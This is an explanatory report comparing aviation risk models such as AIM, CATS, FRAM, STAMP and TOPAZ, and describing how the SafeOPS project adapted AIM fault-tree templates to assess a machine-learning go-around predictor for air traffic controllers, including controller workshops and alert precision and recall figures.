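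The map records each tool's expected effect on each mistake, along with possible misuses of the tool. The team identified these misuses with operational experts during sessions with prototypes, and used the record of them to plan training and working methods.

The map replaces a broad guess about a system with many narrow ones that other people can see and dispute. Mehadhebi considers the general categories complete, which is plausible because a planning controller who lets a conflict through either knew of it or did not. But complete categories only guarantee that every mistake fits into one of them, and somebody still has to think of the mistake. Without probabilities, the map also cannot show whether a tool that prevents three kinds of mistake and encourages a fourth does more good than harm, so it cannot replace the calculation of success and failure.

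The second part is to study controllers at work on real or simulated traffic. The French team used software that removes one instruction from the record and extends the aircraft's path as if the controller had never given it. This shows whether the instruction prevented a conflict and how early the controller gave it. Analysts can compare many instructions to see how the controller was planning and whether the plan was breaking down.

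The analysts applied the model to the 2009 Toulouse trial of electronic flight strips, where some controllers said they had lost track of the traffic. They wanted to know whether actual mistakes lay behind these reports. Besides the forgotten entries and the badly tuned sequencing tool, they saw a risk that controllers would receive so many alarms about missing entries that they would start ignoring them. Because it is dangerous for a controller to clear a climb to one height but enter a lower one, the analysis led to a requirement that the system base its conflict alarm on the height the pilot has selected in the cockpit, which does not depend on the controller's entry. The new French system does this.

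This solves part of the problem, because the analysts learned of mistakes without having to guess them. Mehadhebi reports that a few hours of traffic are enough to tell whether controllers' ways of working still suit the new system. But such a short exercise can miss rare mistakes. The exercise with the badly tuned tool involved 40 aircraft, so a mistake that occurred with none of them could still have a true rate as high as 7% per aircraft, at the usual 95% confidence level. The controllers were also new to the system, so some of their mistakes would disappear with experience, and they had no time to form the habits that come from long reliance on a tool.

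Analysts also lack the evidence at the start of a project, when they need success requirements, because they cannot watch controllers use a tool until a prototype exists. Mehadhebi accepts that any model of how errors spread may omit a mechanism or get its frequency wrong, so he recommends studying live traffic. The first success requirements are therefore guesses, and later evidence helps only if the project can still change the tool.

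## Choosing a risk model for an AI tool, 2021

SafeOPS was at an early stage in 2021. It had held workshops with controllers on how they might use go-around predictions, but did not yet know how well its software would predict go-arounds. To choose a risk model, Humm and Abate started with a catalogue of more than 800 safety analysis methods and narrowed it to seven.

They considered only models of a whole system. This excluded the fault tree as a separate technique, although several of the seven models contain fault trees. Each model also had to be well established in aviation, and the project team had to know enough to adapt it. They then compared AIM with the other six on paper.

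### Twelve criteria

The workshops shaped the criteria. A badly handled go-around could lead to anything from a loss of separation to a flight into terrain, so a model of one type of accident would not be enough. Controllers were also likely to use the predictions differently depending on how the screen showed them. Humm and Abate therefore required the model to:

- cover the whole working environment, include both normal and problematic approaches, and link every risk to the hazard it could cause
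- show how the tool changes existing risk, both when controllers use it live and when analysts use it offline
- fit into the service provider's existing safety management
- account for four ways the tool could do harm, namely misleading, wrong or late predictions, a poor display, mistakes in using the predictions, and misuse or rejection of the tool

These bullets contain ten criteria. Humm and Abate added two less strict ones, worded with "should" instead of "shall": the model should express risk in numbers, and it should already be validated for air traffic management.

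They graded each model as meeting, partly meeting or not meeting each criterion. A model partly met a criterion if it had something to offer but needed further development. All criteria counted equally, and they would choose the model that met the most.

| Model | How it represents an accident | Meets | Partly meets | Does not meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident-Incident Model (AIM) | Barriers fail, for reasons set out in fault trees | 12 | 0 | 0 |
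| Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS) | Event sequences and fault trees, joined in a network of probabilities | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| ASCOS accident model | Event sequences and fault trees | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic Organization and Perturbation AnalyZer (TOPAZ) | Simulated people and machines interact | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Normal variations in several functions combine | 6 | 5 | 1 |
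| Model of ATM Reality in Action (MARIA) | No accident model, only a map of the functions of air traffic management | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Systems-Theoretic Accident Modelling and Processes (STAMP) | Control is inadequate somewhere in a feedback loop | 3 | 3 | 6 |

SafeOPS chose AIM mainly because it already described the existing risks. Its 2020 release had 17 templates, and an analyst could add a base event to one of them and see how the risk changed. With several of the other models, SafeOPS would have had to model current go-arounds before it could add the tool. EUROCONTROL also used AIM already, and SESAR had built its safety procedure around it.

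Humm and Abate conceded that some of AIM's failure rates were estimates and that others did not exist, though they expected better data collection to solve this. They also noted that only aviation used the model, so it had not benefited from the ideas of other industries. They found no information on how to model live predictions in AIM.

This last concession makes the perfect score seem generous. AIM got full marks for all four kinds of harm the tool could do, while MARIA and STAMP failed on three of them, partly because they did not cover the human side of new predictive tools. Yet Humm and Abate also credit STAMP with accounting for human error. They seem to have given AIM credit for what an analyst could add to it, without doing the same for MARIA and STAMP.

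The margin over CATS was also narrow. CATS met all ten strict criteria and could express risk in numbers, so it lost only on the weaker criterion of validation in air traffic management. None of the twelve criteria covered a model's ability to represent failures that depend on each other or on the exact timing of events.

### Event sequences and Bayesian networks

The work that led to CATS began after a Boeing 747 freighter hit an apartment complex in Amsterdam in October 1992, when the city's airport was planning to expand. The Dutch government started calculating the risk to people living near airports, but its statistical model used general accident rates and could not show which measures would reduce them. In 2001, parliament required a model of the causes of accidents. A consortium led by Delft University of Technology developed CATS in response, and the Netherlands Ministry of Transport's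 *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) describes it. The consortium included John Spouge, who co-wrote the IRP assessment.

An event sequence diagram begins with an initiating event, such as a take-off with ice on the wings. It branches at each "pivotal" event, such as whether the crew keeps control. Every path ends in an accident or a safe outcome. Fault trees under the events give the probabilities. CATS contains 33 such scenarios.

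So far this resembles AIM, but the modellers then converted all the diagrams and trees into a single Bayesian network. In a fault tree, an event either happens or does not, and the gates determine what follows. In a Bayesian network, the probability of an event can depend on the state of any event or condition that influences it. For two failures, B and C, the calculation is:

P(B and C) = P(B) × P(C given B)

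The AND gate described earlier is the special case in which B makes no difference to C. Because the network links all the scenarios, it can represent, for example, the relationships between engine failure, running out of fuel and go-arounds. It can also use a range of values where a tree requires a single figure. The best argument for CATS is that it produces a probability without assuming independence.

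The drawback is that the model needs a huge amount of data. The modellers had to find or estimate a few thousand numbers. For an equipment failure, they needed to know how often it had led to an accident, how often it had not, and on how many flights the equipment had worked. The ministry's report warns that errors of a factor of 1.5 soon build up to orders of magnitude, and six of them in the same direction do multiply to a factor of 11. The modellers could not validate the numbers independently, because they had barely enough data to build the model. They replied that the expert opinions on which most safety decisions rest are just as uncertain.

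Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues (2014), in *Risk models and accident scenarios in the total aviation system*, reused the event sequences and fault trees of CATS for ASCOS, a European project on certifying new aviation products. Their main addition was a method for anticipating future risks. Analysts start from a list of expected changes in aviation, identify observable events that would be early signs of a new hazard, and link those events to the trees. If an event has no suitable place, they extend the tree. This is attractive for an AI tool, whose failures cannot appear in past incident reports. Humm and Abate objected that a model of all aviation could include only some of the causal relationships, and that the model had no barriers with failure rates of their own.

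### Functions, variations and control loops

NAV Portugal, the country's air navigation service provider, developed MARIA because it thought existing models either lacked the overall picture or did not show how the parts interact. The modellers begin with very broad functions and divide them until they reach tasks that a particular person or machine performs. For each task, such as resolving a conflict, a diagram shows the information it needs, the result it produces and the resources it uses.

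An analyst can therefore follow one piece of information to every task that depends on it. In the SESAR study of wrong entry heights, a map like this would have shown that both controllers relied on the same figure. But such a map is static, has no probabilities, and takes long consultation with controllers to build.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM. He holds that success and failure both come from the way people constantly adjust their work to the time, information and equipment they have. These adjustments usually keep the system running, but sometimes several small ones coincide and reinforce each other, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

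A FRAM analyst describes each function by its input, its output, the resources and time it needs, what controls it and what must be in place before it can start. The analyst then considers how the output might vary, for instance by coming late, and how that would affect other functions. The Sydney incident suits this approach well because it had no single large failure to put at the centre of a tree.

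*Studying hazards for resilience modelling in ATM* (Stroeve, Everdij and Blom, 2011) provides evidence for Hollnagel's view of normal work. Researchers interviewed five controllers and two pilots from four European countries for the paper. Many hazards had no written procedure, and the controllers and pilots relied on training, experience and their sense of normal work. A model that contains only procedures and departures from them would leave out much of how they handled these hazards.

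The same paper identifies FRAM's main weakness as the lack of a systematic way to work through combinations of function outputs. In one study of a low-altitude warning system, analysts assumed that each output could be early, on time or late, and precise, acceptable or imprecise. This gives nine possibilities per function, so ten functions have about 3.5 billion combinations. The analysts examined one set of conditions with pen and paper. SafeOPS also wanted probabilities, which FRAM does not produce.

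In STAMP, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, safety is a problem of control. A controller (here a person, a machine or an organisation) gives instructions to a process, receives feedback and keeps a model of the process's state. This pattern repeats at higher levels, up to managers and regulators. An accident can happen without any component breaking, for example when late feedback leaves the controller's model out of date.

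Mogles, Padget and Bosse, in *Contrasting STAMP and formal systemic approaches for incident analysis in aviation*, say that STAMP is known for its thoroughness. Humm and Abate cite studies in which STAMP revealed more hazards than conventional methods, but they rated it lower because they considered it better suited to investigating accidents than to assessing new technology. They did not discuss System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson had developed from STAMP to study hazards before they cause accidents.

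STPA has two main steps. Analysts first ask how each instruction could create a hazard by being missing, wrong, badly timed or not followed. They then look for possible causes.

Such an analysis of the go-around predictor might find that a take-off clearance is hazardous if the next arrival is about to go around. The controller might give the clearance because the screen shows no predicted go-around, and take this as a sign that the aircraft will land, which is the inference Beller and colleagues warn against. The software could be working to specification, since its designers know that it will miss some go-arounds. An analyst could also put this case in a fault tree, but would be less likely to think of it while listing what might fail.

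### Simulating the people and machines

TOPAZ, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), comes closest to combining this attention to interaction with the numbers SafeOPS needed. It simulates pilots, controllers and machines as "agents". Each agent has its own picture of where the others are and what they intend, which may be wrong or out of date. Human agents divide their attention among several tasks, and they may plan less far ahead and work less accurately as demands grow.

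The analysts first collect hazards, largely from brainstorming sessions with pilots and controllers, and build as many as they can into the agents. The computer then runs the scenario up to millions of times, varying details such as when an aircraft enters the runway and how long a pilot takes to brake. The analysts estimate the probability of a collision from the share of runs that end in one. They use special techniques to find rare outcomes faster, since a one-in-a-million risk would otherwise produce about one collision in a million runs. Finally, they estimate how much the simplifications and omitted hazards might change the result.

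Stroeve (2016), in *Runway Collision Risk*, reports results for a scenario in which a lost crew taxis across a runway in front of an aircraft taking off. NLR had simulated this scenario with three levels of equipment in a study published in 2007. The table gives the chance of a collision per take-off, partly calculated from the reduction factors he reports.

| Equipment | Good visibility | Visibility of 400 to 1,500 metres |
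|---|---|---|
| Ground surveillance without alerts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Alerts for the controller | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 760 |
| Separate alerts for the controller and both crews | About 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 6,200 |

As in the Schiphol simulation, the controller's alert makes almost no difference in good visibility, because the pilots have usually already reacted. In poor visibility, it reduces the risk by a factor of 3.8.

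An analyst who gives the alert a single failure rate has to average over these conditions. If 5% of such incursions happened in poor visibility, the controller's alert would reduce the overall risk by a factor of about 1.7. At an airport where 20% did, the factor would be about 2.7. A failure rate taken from the first airport would be wrong at the second, even with identical equipment and controllers. The analyst could draw a separate tree for each level of visibility, but the timing of the incursion and each person's reaction speed also matter, and there would soon be too many trees to manage.

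A go-around predictor raises the same difficulty. The controller can hold the departure if the warning comes ten seconds before the take-off clearance, but the aircraft may already be rolling if it comes ten seconds after. A single probability that the controller "fails to use the prediction" does not distinguish between these cases.

### One runway incursion, two assessments

*Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) compares two assessments of the same scenario, looking at the estimated risk and the factors that influenced it most. One assessment used an event tree, in which each defence either works or fails. The other used a multi-agent simulation of the kind in TOPAZ.

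The event tree gave a considerably lower collision risk. Stroeve says this is because it did not sufficiently account for how the contributions of the pilots, the controller and the alerting system depend on one another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pilots, the controller and the alert each fail to prevent a collision in 10% of incursions. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or once in 1,000. Now suppose that the 10% is an average, and that each defence fails 5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 55% of the time in the worst tenth of cases. The chance that all three fail is then:

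0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 0.0168

This is once in 60, or about 17 times as often, although each defence's average performance is unchanged. Almost all the collisions happen in the bad conditions.

Dependence can also reduce risk. A controller who notices that a crew is not reacting may call again, so one person's failure makes another's success more likely. A tree that treats these events as independent would overestimate the risk. Trees can in principle include either effect through conditional probabilities, but these are very hard to obtain for air traffic.

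The study also found that the analyst could trace the risk in the event tree to individual people and systems and the relations between them, whereas the risk in the simulation emerged only from the whole set of interactions. This is a problem for AIM, because an analyst using it begins by deciding which base events a tool will affect and then works upwards.

The comparison covers only one scenario and comes from the group that developed the simulation method. Collisions are too rare to check which estimate was more accurate. The explanation is the strongest part of the result, because shared conditions such as fog do weaken several defences at once. How much the estimates would differ in another scenario, such as a go-around behind a departure, is unknown.

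### The case for fixed trees

People who build fault trees have reasons for accepting these limits. Roelen and colleagues say the "great advantage" is that analysts can study very complex systems with a small set of rules and symbols. They point to the nuclear industry, where a 1975 study of reactor accidents used event trees and fault trees. An independent evaluation four years later found shortcomings in the study but still judged it the most complete single picture of the probabilities of reactor accidents. By 1995 the method was well established in the industry. Even Stroeve and his co-authors agree that large audiences can usually understand a finished tree.

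A reader can also trace each number. For example, anyone who doubts the IRP's figure for misjudged separation can look up the two incidents it is based on and try another value. Challenging a simulation takes specialist knowledge, because the reader has to examine its assumptions about how people perceive, plan and react. Humm and Abate also noted that the TOPAZ modelling tool was not readily available.

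Existing risk models can also be reused. *Quantifying Risk in Commercial Aviation with Fault Trees and Event Sequence Diagrams* (Dillon-Merrill, Bier and colleagues, 2014) explains how the US Federal Aviation Administration built its own model from the European ones. It kept 30 of the CATS scenarios, added five and adapted the trees to American conditions. Experts then compared the trees with past accidents and pointed out missing causes. The resulting model has 4,552 events. The agency hopes to use it to catch side effects across types of accident. For example, changing the landing direction more often to suit the wind might prevent runway overruns but confuse crews and controllers and cause more runway incursions.

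This model also inherited the weakness. Its trees did not yet include most dependencies between events. For instance, a landing gear fault can make a crew abandon a take-off and also make it harder to stop. Dillon-Merrill and colleagues list modelling such dependencies among the main remaining tasks, along with finding probabilities for all the events and learning from near misses, which a tree records only as accidents that did not happen.

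Simulations, like trees, can be reused. According to Stroeve, NLR's simulations can supply collision risks for large sets of runway incursion scenarios. Humm and Abate doubted that analysts could easily introduce a change into TOPAZ and follow its effects, but Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker had used this kind of simulation to assess a future procedure for lining up on the runway with the help of a new guidance system.

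The strongest argument for AIM is its fit with existing safety management. SESAR requires its projects to use AIM when they develop a new solution for operational use. If SafeOPS had chosen a simulation, a later project putting the predictor into service would still have had to translate the results into AIM's barriers and precursors.

A simulation would also have left out some of what SafeOPS most needed to know. In their 2011 paper, Stroeve and colleagues checked 266 air traffic hazards against the components then available for multi-agent simulation. The components covered 58% of the hazards well, 11% partly and 30% not at all. The two largest groups of hazards not fully covered, with nine each, were how people handle inconsistent, confusing or uncertain information, and how their trust in a system affects their performance. Both are central to a tool that shows controllers a probability.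 The 58% reflects an early stage of the method, since the researchers intended to fill these gaps and *Agent-Based Modelling of Hazards in ATM*, by Bosse, Sharpanskykh, Treur and colleagues, describes a follow-up in three phases.

A fault tree can include almost any hazard, including misplaced trust, because an analyst can add it as an event. But adding the event does not show when or how often controllers come to trust a tool too much, and the analyst still has to find a probability for it.

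## Adapting the model to a go-around predictor, 2022

By the spring of 2022, SafeOPS had a first version of its software and had asked controllers how they would use it. The software and the controllers' answers both shaped the changes to the AIM templates, because a tool that usually gives no alert causes different problems from one that often gives false alarms.

### The software and its inputs

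The software uses data that a control tower could receive while an aircraft is approaching. Most of the data come from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their position and speed, and METAR, the routine weather report for an airport. The developers turned these data into 32 features describing the flight, its approach, the weather and the airport. Humm and Abate report that the developers compared nine machine learning models and chose gradient boosting, which builds a series of simple decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Decision trees sort cases by their features and are unrelated to fault trees. The developers trained one model for each of two airports, which the project's reports call Airport 1 and Airport 2. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes them as major European hubs.

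The inputs are coarse, with a position about every 10 seconds and a weather report only every 20 minutes. Flight recorders store much finer data, but a tower cannot get them in real time. The inputs also cover only the approaching aircraft and the weather, not the traffic on the runway. Humm and Abate therefore say that the software can at best predict go-arounds that pilots decide on. In the Sydney incident of 2019, the trainee controller ordered the go-around because the departing A330 was still on the runway, which these data would not have shown.

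For each approach, the software calculates a probability, and the screen shows an alert if the probability is above a threshold. Abate and Humm based their safety assessment on these assumptions:

- The alert appears when the aircraft is about 4 to 6 nautical miles from the runway.
- Between 80% and 90% of alerts are correct (the precision).
- The tool predicts about 20% of all go-arounds (the recall).
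- Traffic is busy, with gaps of about 4 nautical miles between arrivals, or 5 to 6 if their wake categories differ.

The aircraft's symbol on the radar screen turns orange, and the letters "GA" appear next to it and stay there until the aircraft has landed or completed the go-around. At 140 knots, an aircraft takes about 100 seconds to fly 4 nautical miles and 155 seconds to fly 6. If two arrivals are 4 miles apart, the one in front reaches the runway just as the one behind comes within 4 miles of it. A late alert therefore appears at about the time the controller has to decide whether to send a departure into the gap.

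### Why controllers wanted few alerts

Humm and Abate held eleven workshops between July 2021 and February 2022 and interviewed nine controllers for four hours each. The software could not yet run on live traffic, so the researchers showed animations of real flights on a simulated radar screen. The controllers went through their tasks one by one, first as they normally did them and then with a prediction on the screen. They considered both an almost certain go-around and one with a probability of 50% or less.

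The display they discussed could show the probability as a percentage beside the aircraft's call sign. Four of the nine thought a controller might read the number as part of the call sign, and two found it hard to interpret. One liked the idea of watching the probability rise or fall. Six preferred a plain warning that appeared only above a certain threshold, typically 90% or higher.

Their views on the two kinds of error do not explain this preference. All nine said that a missed go-around would leave them no worse off than today, when every go-around comes as a surprise. They did not see a false alert as a safety problem either, although it could reduce capacity if they held back a departure unnecessarily. If both errors are tolerable, a lower threshold looks attractive because the tool would catch more go-arounds.

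According to the task analysis, a controller who saw even a low probability of a go-around would generally hold the departure until the arrival had landed or gone around, because safety comes before capacity. The controller might let the departure go in good visibility if both aircraft were in the same wake category. Otherwise, a low-probability alert would take up as much runway time as a high-probability one.

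Suppose a lower threshold raised recall from 20% to 60% but cut precision from 90% to 30%. With 3 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, 100,000 approaches would produce 180 correct alerts and 420 false ones, compared with 60 correct and about 7 false at the original threshold. Controllers would get 120 more correct alerts but also more than 400 additional false alarms, each of which could delay a departure. Many of the additional correct alerts would concern go-arounds with no other aircraft nearby.

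The controllers said they look at an aircraft's details for only a few seconds and would not remember a changing percentage. Seven of the nine said their use of the tool would depend on its reliability, and that they would want to be able to switch it off if it performed poorly. Most wanted to see the reason for a prediction only on request.

The controllers also wanted the alert as early as possible. They usually first check an arriving aircraft 8 to 10 nautical miles out, and they thought a warning at 4 miles would be almost too late to change their plans. But predictions are less precise when the aircraft is farther away, so Humm and Abate recommended giving up some warning time for accuracy.

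These interviews are good evidence of what controllers would accept but weaker evidence on safety, because nine people watching an animation could not tell which threshold would prevent the most conflicts.

### Counting the errors

The recall of 20% means that most go-arounds still come without warning. For 100,000 approaches, with 3 go-arounds per 1,000, the calculation is:

- Go-arounds: 100,000 × 0.003 = 300
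- Go-arounds predicted: 300 × 0.20 = 60
- Go-arounds missed: 300 − 60 = 240
- All alerts: 60 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 67
- False alerts: 67 − 60 = 7

If the precision were 80%, there would be 75 alerts, of which 15 would be false.

An alert raises the probability of a go-around from 0.3% to 90%. Without an alert, the probability falls by only a fifth, to 0.24%, since 240 of the 99,933 approaches with no alert still end in a go-around. This is why Beller and colleagues warn controllers not to treat the absence of an alert as a prediction of a landing.

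The assumed 20% understates how much the two airports differed. Humm and Abate report 43% recall and 90% precision at Airport 1, and 21% recall and 91% precision at Airport 2. Their data had 35 go-arounds per 10,000 approaches, slightly more than the European average. The table applies these figures to 100,000 approaches.

| | Assumed figures | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-arounds | 300 | 350 | 350 |
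| Correct alerts | 60 | 150 | 75 |
| False alerts | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| Missed go-arounds | 240 | 200 | 275 |
| Chance of a go-around without an alert | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.28% |

The 20% assumption therefore fits Airport 2 but understates what the software could do at Airport 1, where it still missed more than half of the go-arounds.

Go-arounds are so rare that predicting a landing for every aircraft at Airport 2 would have been right 99.65% of the time. When the software predicted a landing there, it was right 99.72% of the time. Humm and Abate point out that such figures look good only until one considers the imbalance between landings and go-arounds.

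Alerts would also be rare. Under the assumed figures, about one approach in 1,500 would trigger an alert, so a controller who handled 100 arrivals per shift would see one about every 15 shifts and a false one about every 150. Abate and Humm expect controllers to build trust in the tool mainly by seeing for themselves how accurate it is, which would take a long time at this rate. A controller might work for a year without a false alert and come to assume the alerts are always right, while a colleague whose first alert was false might dismiss the next one.

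### From the controller's tasks to the templates

With these assumptions about the tool, Abate and Humm adapted AIM in five steps:

1. Treat the go-around as a barrier and not as a precursor.
2. List what controllers do to keep a go-around safe.
3. For each of these functions, choose the template for the accident it prevents.
4. Mark the events in the template that a prediction could make more or less likely.
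5. Add events for failures that could happen only because of the tool.

The classification in step 1 determines what counts as an improvement. If an analyst treated the go-around as a precursor, fewer go-arounds would mean less risk, and a crew that continued an unstable approach would seem to make the system safer. Because the go-around is classified as a barrier, the controller should help it succeed, and the analyst asks whether the prediction makes it easier or harder to keep the aircraft clear of other traffic, wake turbulence and the ground.

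| What the controller does | Template | Change to the template |
|---|---|---|
| Manages the runway | Runway Collision | New events for harm caused by predictions |
| Keeps aircraft separated | Mid-Air Collision on final approach | Existing events marked |
| Watches for wake turbulence | Wake encounter on final approach | Existing events marked |
| Gives headings and heights | Controlled Flight Into Terrain | Existing events marked |
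| Cancels a take-off | None available | New runway excursion tree |

The choice of templates came from the workshops. Controllers at both airports had brought up separation and wake turbulence in every scenario, and the task analysis showed how much of their work is checking the runway and issuing clearances for it. Abate and Humm included flight into terrain so that the results would apply to other airports. Controllers at both airports considered the danger abstract, though one at Airport 1 pointed out that an early right turn leads toward the Taunus hills.

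Abate and Humm state that the method assumes the AIM templates are up to date, accurate and complete. They had to start from the 2020 release and did not check it against incidents at the two airports.

The controllers used the precision and recall as a basis for discussion, but these figures did not become probabilities in the trees. Beller and colleagues explain that the modelling treated the tool as a concept and left out detailed data on its performance and reliability. They recommend a full safety assessment once such data exist. The edited trees therefore show where the tool could change the risk, but not yet by how much.

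SafeOPS had also wanted a model to inform controllers about risk while they worked, but the controllers rejected this use. They have little time to read anything during a go-around and would rather spend any extra minutes looking at the traffic. Three of the five controllers who reviewed the edited trees found them too complicated, although they could follow the logic with some guidance. They saw more use for the trees in training and in discussions after a shift.

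### Misleading predictions and the runway

Abate and Humm changed two parts of the Runway Collision template, the group for inadequate information (RBY.1.2) and the single event for a wrong assessment (RBY.1.3):

- RBY.1.2 gained the event RBY.1.2.4, "Misleading go-around prediction".
- RBY.1.3 became two events. In one, the prediction leads the controller to assess the situation wrongly. The other covers every other way in which the controller's mental picture of the traffic can be wrong.

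In the paper, both halves of RBY.1.3 have the code RBY.1.3.1, so the second should presumably be RBY.1.3.2. Splitting the event lets an analyst adjust the estimated risk from the tool without changing the estimate for ordinary misjudgements.

In their example, which could not occur without the tool, a vehicle or aircraft is waiting to cross the runway. The tool falsely predicts that the next arrival will go around (RBY.1.2.4). The controller mistakenly assumes that the runway will stay free (RBY.1.3.1) and clears the crossing. The arriving aircraft continues its landing towards an occupied runway and could hit the crossing traffic if neither the controller nor the pilots react in time.

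Abate and Humm consider it very unlikely, for reasons that depend on the arrival's distance. If the controller has already cleared it to land, a second clearance for the same runway would break the rules. If it is close but not yet cleared, the crossing would violate two principles from controllers' training, "never base control on assumption" and "never clear a potential conflict". If it is far enough away, the controller can let the other traffic cross before clearing the landing, with or without the tool.

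This argument convincingly describes what a controller should do, so it is a reason to give RBY.1.3.1 a low probability. It would not justify leaving the event out, and Abate and Humm keep it in. A fault tree exists to cover cases in which people do not do what they should, and every wrong clearance already in the template also breaks a rule.

A false alert does no harm unless the controller relies on it, so the two new events in the example are stages of a single sequence. The template, however, treats inadequate information and wrong assessment as alternatives, either of which can produce the wrong clearance. If an analyst entered the 7 false alerts per 100,000 approaches as the probability of RBY.1.2.4, the tree would count every false alert as a cause of a wrong clearance. If controllers acted on only one false alert in 100, the result would be 100 times too high. The analyst could avoid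 this by counting only the false alerts that controllers act on and keeping those cases out of RBY.1.3.1.

A controller who trusts the tool may also take the absence of an alert to mean that the aircraft will land, and so neglect to prepare a "plan B". With the assumed figures, the tool misses 240 go-arounds for every 7 false alerts, so there are many more occasions for this mistake than for the one in the crossing example.

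Even a small drop in how prepared controllers are for go-arounds without an alert could cancel the tool's benefit. Suppose an alert halves the chance that the controller mishandles a go-around. Over 100,000 approaches, this helps in 60 of 300 go-arounds. If being slightly less prepared raised the chance of mishandling each of the other 240 by an eighth, the additional failures would equal the ones prevented (240 × 0.125 = 60 × 0.5).

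All five controllers whom Abate and Humm asked about this said they would always prepare for a go-around, whatever the tool showed. Their training supports the claim, but none of them had used the tool, and people who gradually become less prepared may not notice. Abate and Humm propose special training and written guidelines stating that the tool is not a landing predictor.

An alert might also do harm by distracting the controller from the status of the runway or from a call to another controller. One controller expected the alert to require some effort, because planning actively for a go-around takes more thought than keeping a rough plan B in mind. This effort would be wasted if the alert were false.

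### More time to keep aircraft apart

In the template for a mid-air collision on final approach, Abate and Humm added no events. They marked existing ones that should become less likely to fail if the controller has more time and a better picture of the traffic:

| Event in the template | What an early alert could change |
|---|---|
| The controller forms an accurate picture of the traffic (MYZ.1.1.1) | The controller looks at the arrival and the aircraft around it sooner |
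| The controller detects a conflict and acts in time (MBZ.1.3.1 and MBX.1.5.1) | The controller can act before the pilots report the go-around |
| The controller instructs the pilots correctly (MBX.1.5.2) | There is more time to choose the words and check that the crew repeats them correctly |

Today the controller's response effectively begins only when the crew reports the go-around. If an aircraft has just taken off from the same runway, the controller must restore the radar minimum of 3 nautical miles between the two as soon as possible or, in good weather, keep them apart by sight. The controller can stop the departing aircraft's climb at 4,000 feet, below the 5,000 feet at which the missed approach levels off, or send it straight ahead so that it does not turn across the other aircraft's path. Controllers are more reluctant to turn the arriving aircraft, whose crew is already busy.

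With a correct alert at 4 nautical miles, the controller could do some of this in advance. The controller could give the departing aircraft its height limit while the arriving aircraft is still descending, and tell the arriving crew which way to turn if they go around. If the departing aircraft is still waiting to take off, the safest option is to keep it on the ground.

Abate and Humm expect no harm to separation from a false alert, since the controller can return to the original plan when the aircraft lands. The only possible drawback they mention is overconfidence after a missing alert. Overconfidence matters more for separation than on the runway, because a controller who is not ready for a go-around may have just sent a departure into its path. The modified Runway Collision template has an event that can represent this misjudgement, but the mid-air template has only its original events.

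A single alert helps with all the marked events, so they also improve together or not at all. Suppose two of them must both fail before separation is lost, and an alert halves the chance of each failure. If 20% of go-arounds come with an alert, the average failure rate of each event falls by 10%. An AND gate with independent inputs would then predict a 19% reduction in losses of separation (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The actual reduction would be 15%, because the rate falls by three quarters in a fifth of the cases and stays the same in the rest. The difference is modest here, but it comes from the tool itself and would exist even if the two failures were previously unrelated.

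### Wake turbulence and terrain

For wake encounters, Abate and Humm marked events in the controller's management of spacing. A controller with more time to check the types, speeds and climb rates of both aircraft is less likely to misread or forget one of these details.

One controller said a near-certain alert would also let controllers hold a heavy departure when a medium or light aircraft approaching behind it was about to go around and could fly into its wake. Controllers cannot take this precaution for every approach, because the huge gaps required would cause delays. They instead plan to order an immediate turn if a go-around happens. When it begins within the last 2 nautical miles, the aircraft has little flying time before it reaches the wake, so the crew may have to turn or climb steeply. Making the precaution practical on the few occasions that justify the delay is a stronger argument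 for the tool than a general gain in awareness.

In the terrain template, the marked events concern wrong or unsuitable instructions from the controller. The danger arises when the published missed approach is blocked and the controller has to improvise a different heading. One of the earliest precursors of the accident is the crew flying towards high ground on the controller's instruction. An alert gives the controller time to plan a safe heading and the crew time to prepare for it. The controllers saw hardly any effect at their own two airports but thought the tool might help in mountainous areas.

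### The missing take-off template

The lack of a template for cancelled take-offs matters for this tool because an alert may appear when a departing aircraft is already rolling. A controller might then cancel the take-off to avoid having two aircraft close together in the air.

Crews can abandon a take-off safely only up to a certain speed, known as V1, which depends on the aircraft, its weight and the runway. Above that speed, the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. Abate and Humm drew a new tree in which a rejected take-off leads to a runway excursion. The new barrier is the controller's management of the take-off, and it can fail in three ways:

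- The controller misjudges the situation, for example because the aircraft is already too fast.
- The controller does not get the instruction across to the crew properly.
- The crew reacts too slowly or does not carry out the instruction as expected.

This accident can happen even when the tool correctly predicts a go-around, because cancelling the take-off at high speed may be more dangerous than letting both aircraft fly. In the runway-crossing example, by contrast, a perfect predictor would remove the danger. Better precision would therefore reduce the new risk the tool creates at runway crossings, but leave the new risk from cancelled take-offs largely in place.

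The controllers thought it very unlikely that anyone would cancel a take-off because of a prediction. An aborted take-off gives them and the crew more work than two aircraft close together in the air. It can also overheat the brakes, which may cause a fire or, more often, a long delay. One controller recalled an aircraft that aborted its take-off at about 90 knots and then had to wait some 30 minutes to depart. The controllers could imagine cancelling a take-off only in exceptional circumstances, such as a police helicopter in the path of the missed approach or an arriving aircraft with control or radio problems.

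This response had seemed more viable in the earlier workshops. In their task analysis, Humm and Abate listed cancelling the clearance as an option if the departure was still slow enough. The two accounts are compatible, since controllers can have an option they don't want to use, but the difference shows how much the assessment depends on asking controllers about a specific situation. One controller also thought an early alert might allow them to stop a departure before it reached a dangerous speed.

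The new tree has no failure rates. The template would be worth having if a tool made this rare event more common, but the data would come only after controllers had started using the tool.

### Finding pathways that are not in the template

AIM made the tool's benefits fairly easy to find. Its templates already contain late detection, incomplete pictures of the traffic and wrong instructions, so the analysts could go through them and mark whatever more time would improve. The harms were harder to find, as no event in the 2020 release suggested that a controller might clear a crossing because of a false prediction, or stop a departure because of a true one. Abate and Humm found these possibilities by imagining how a controller might act on an alert and then asking controllers whether this was realistic.

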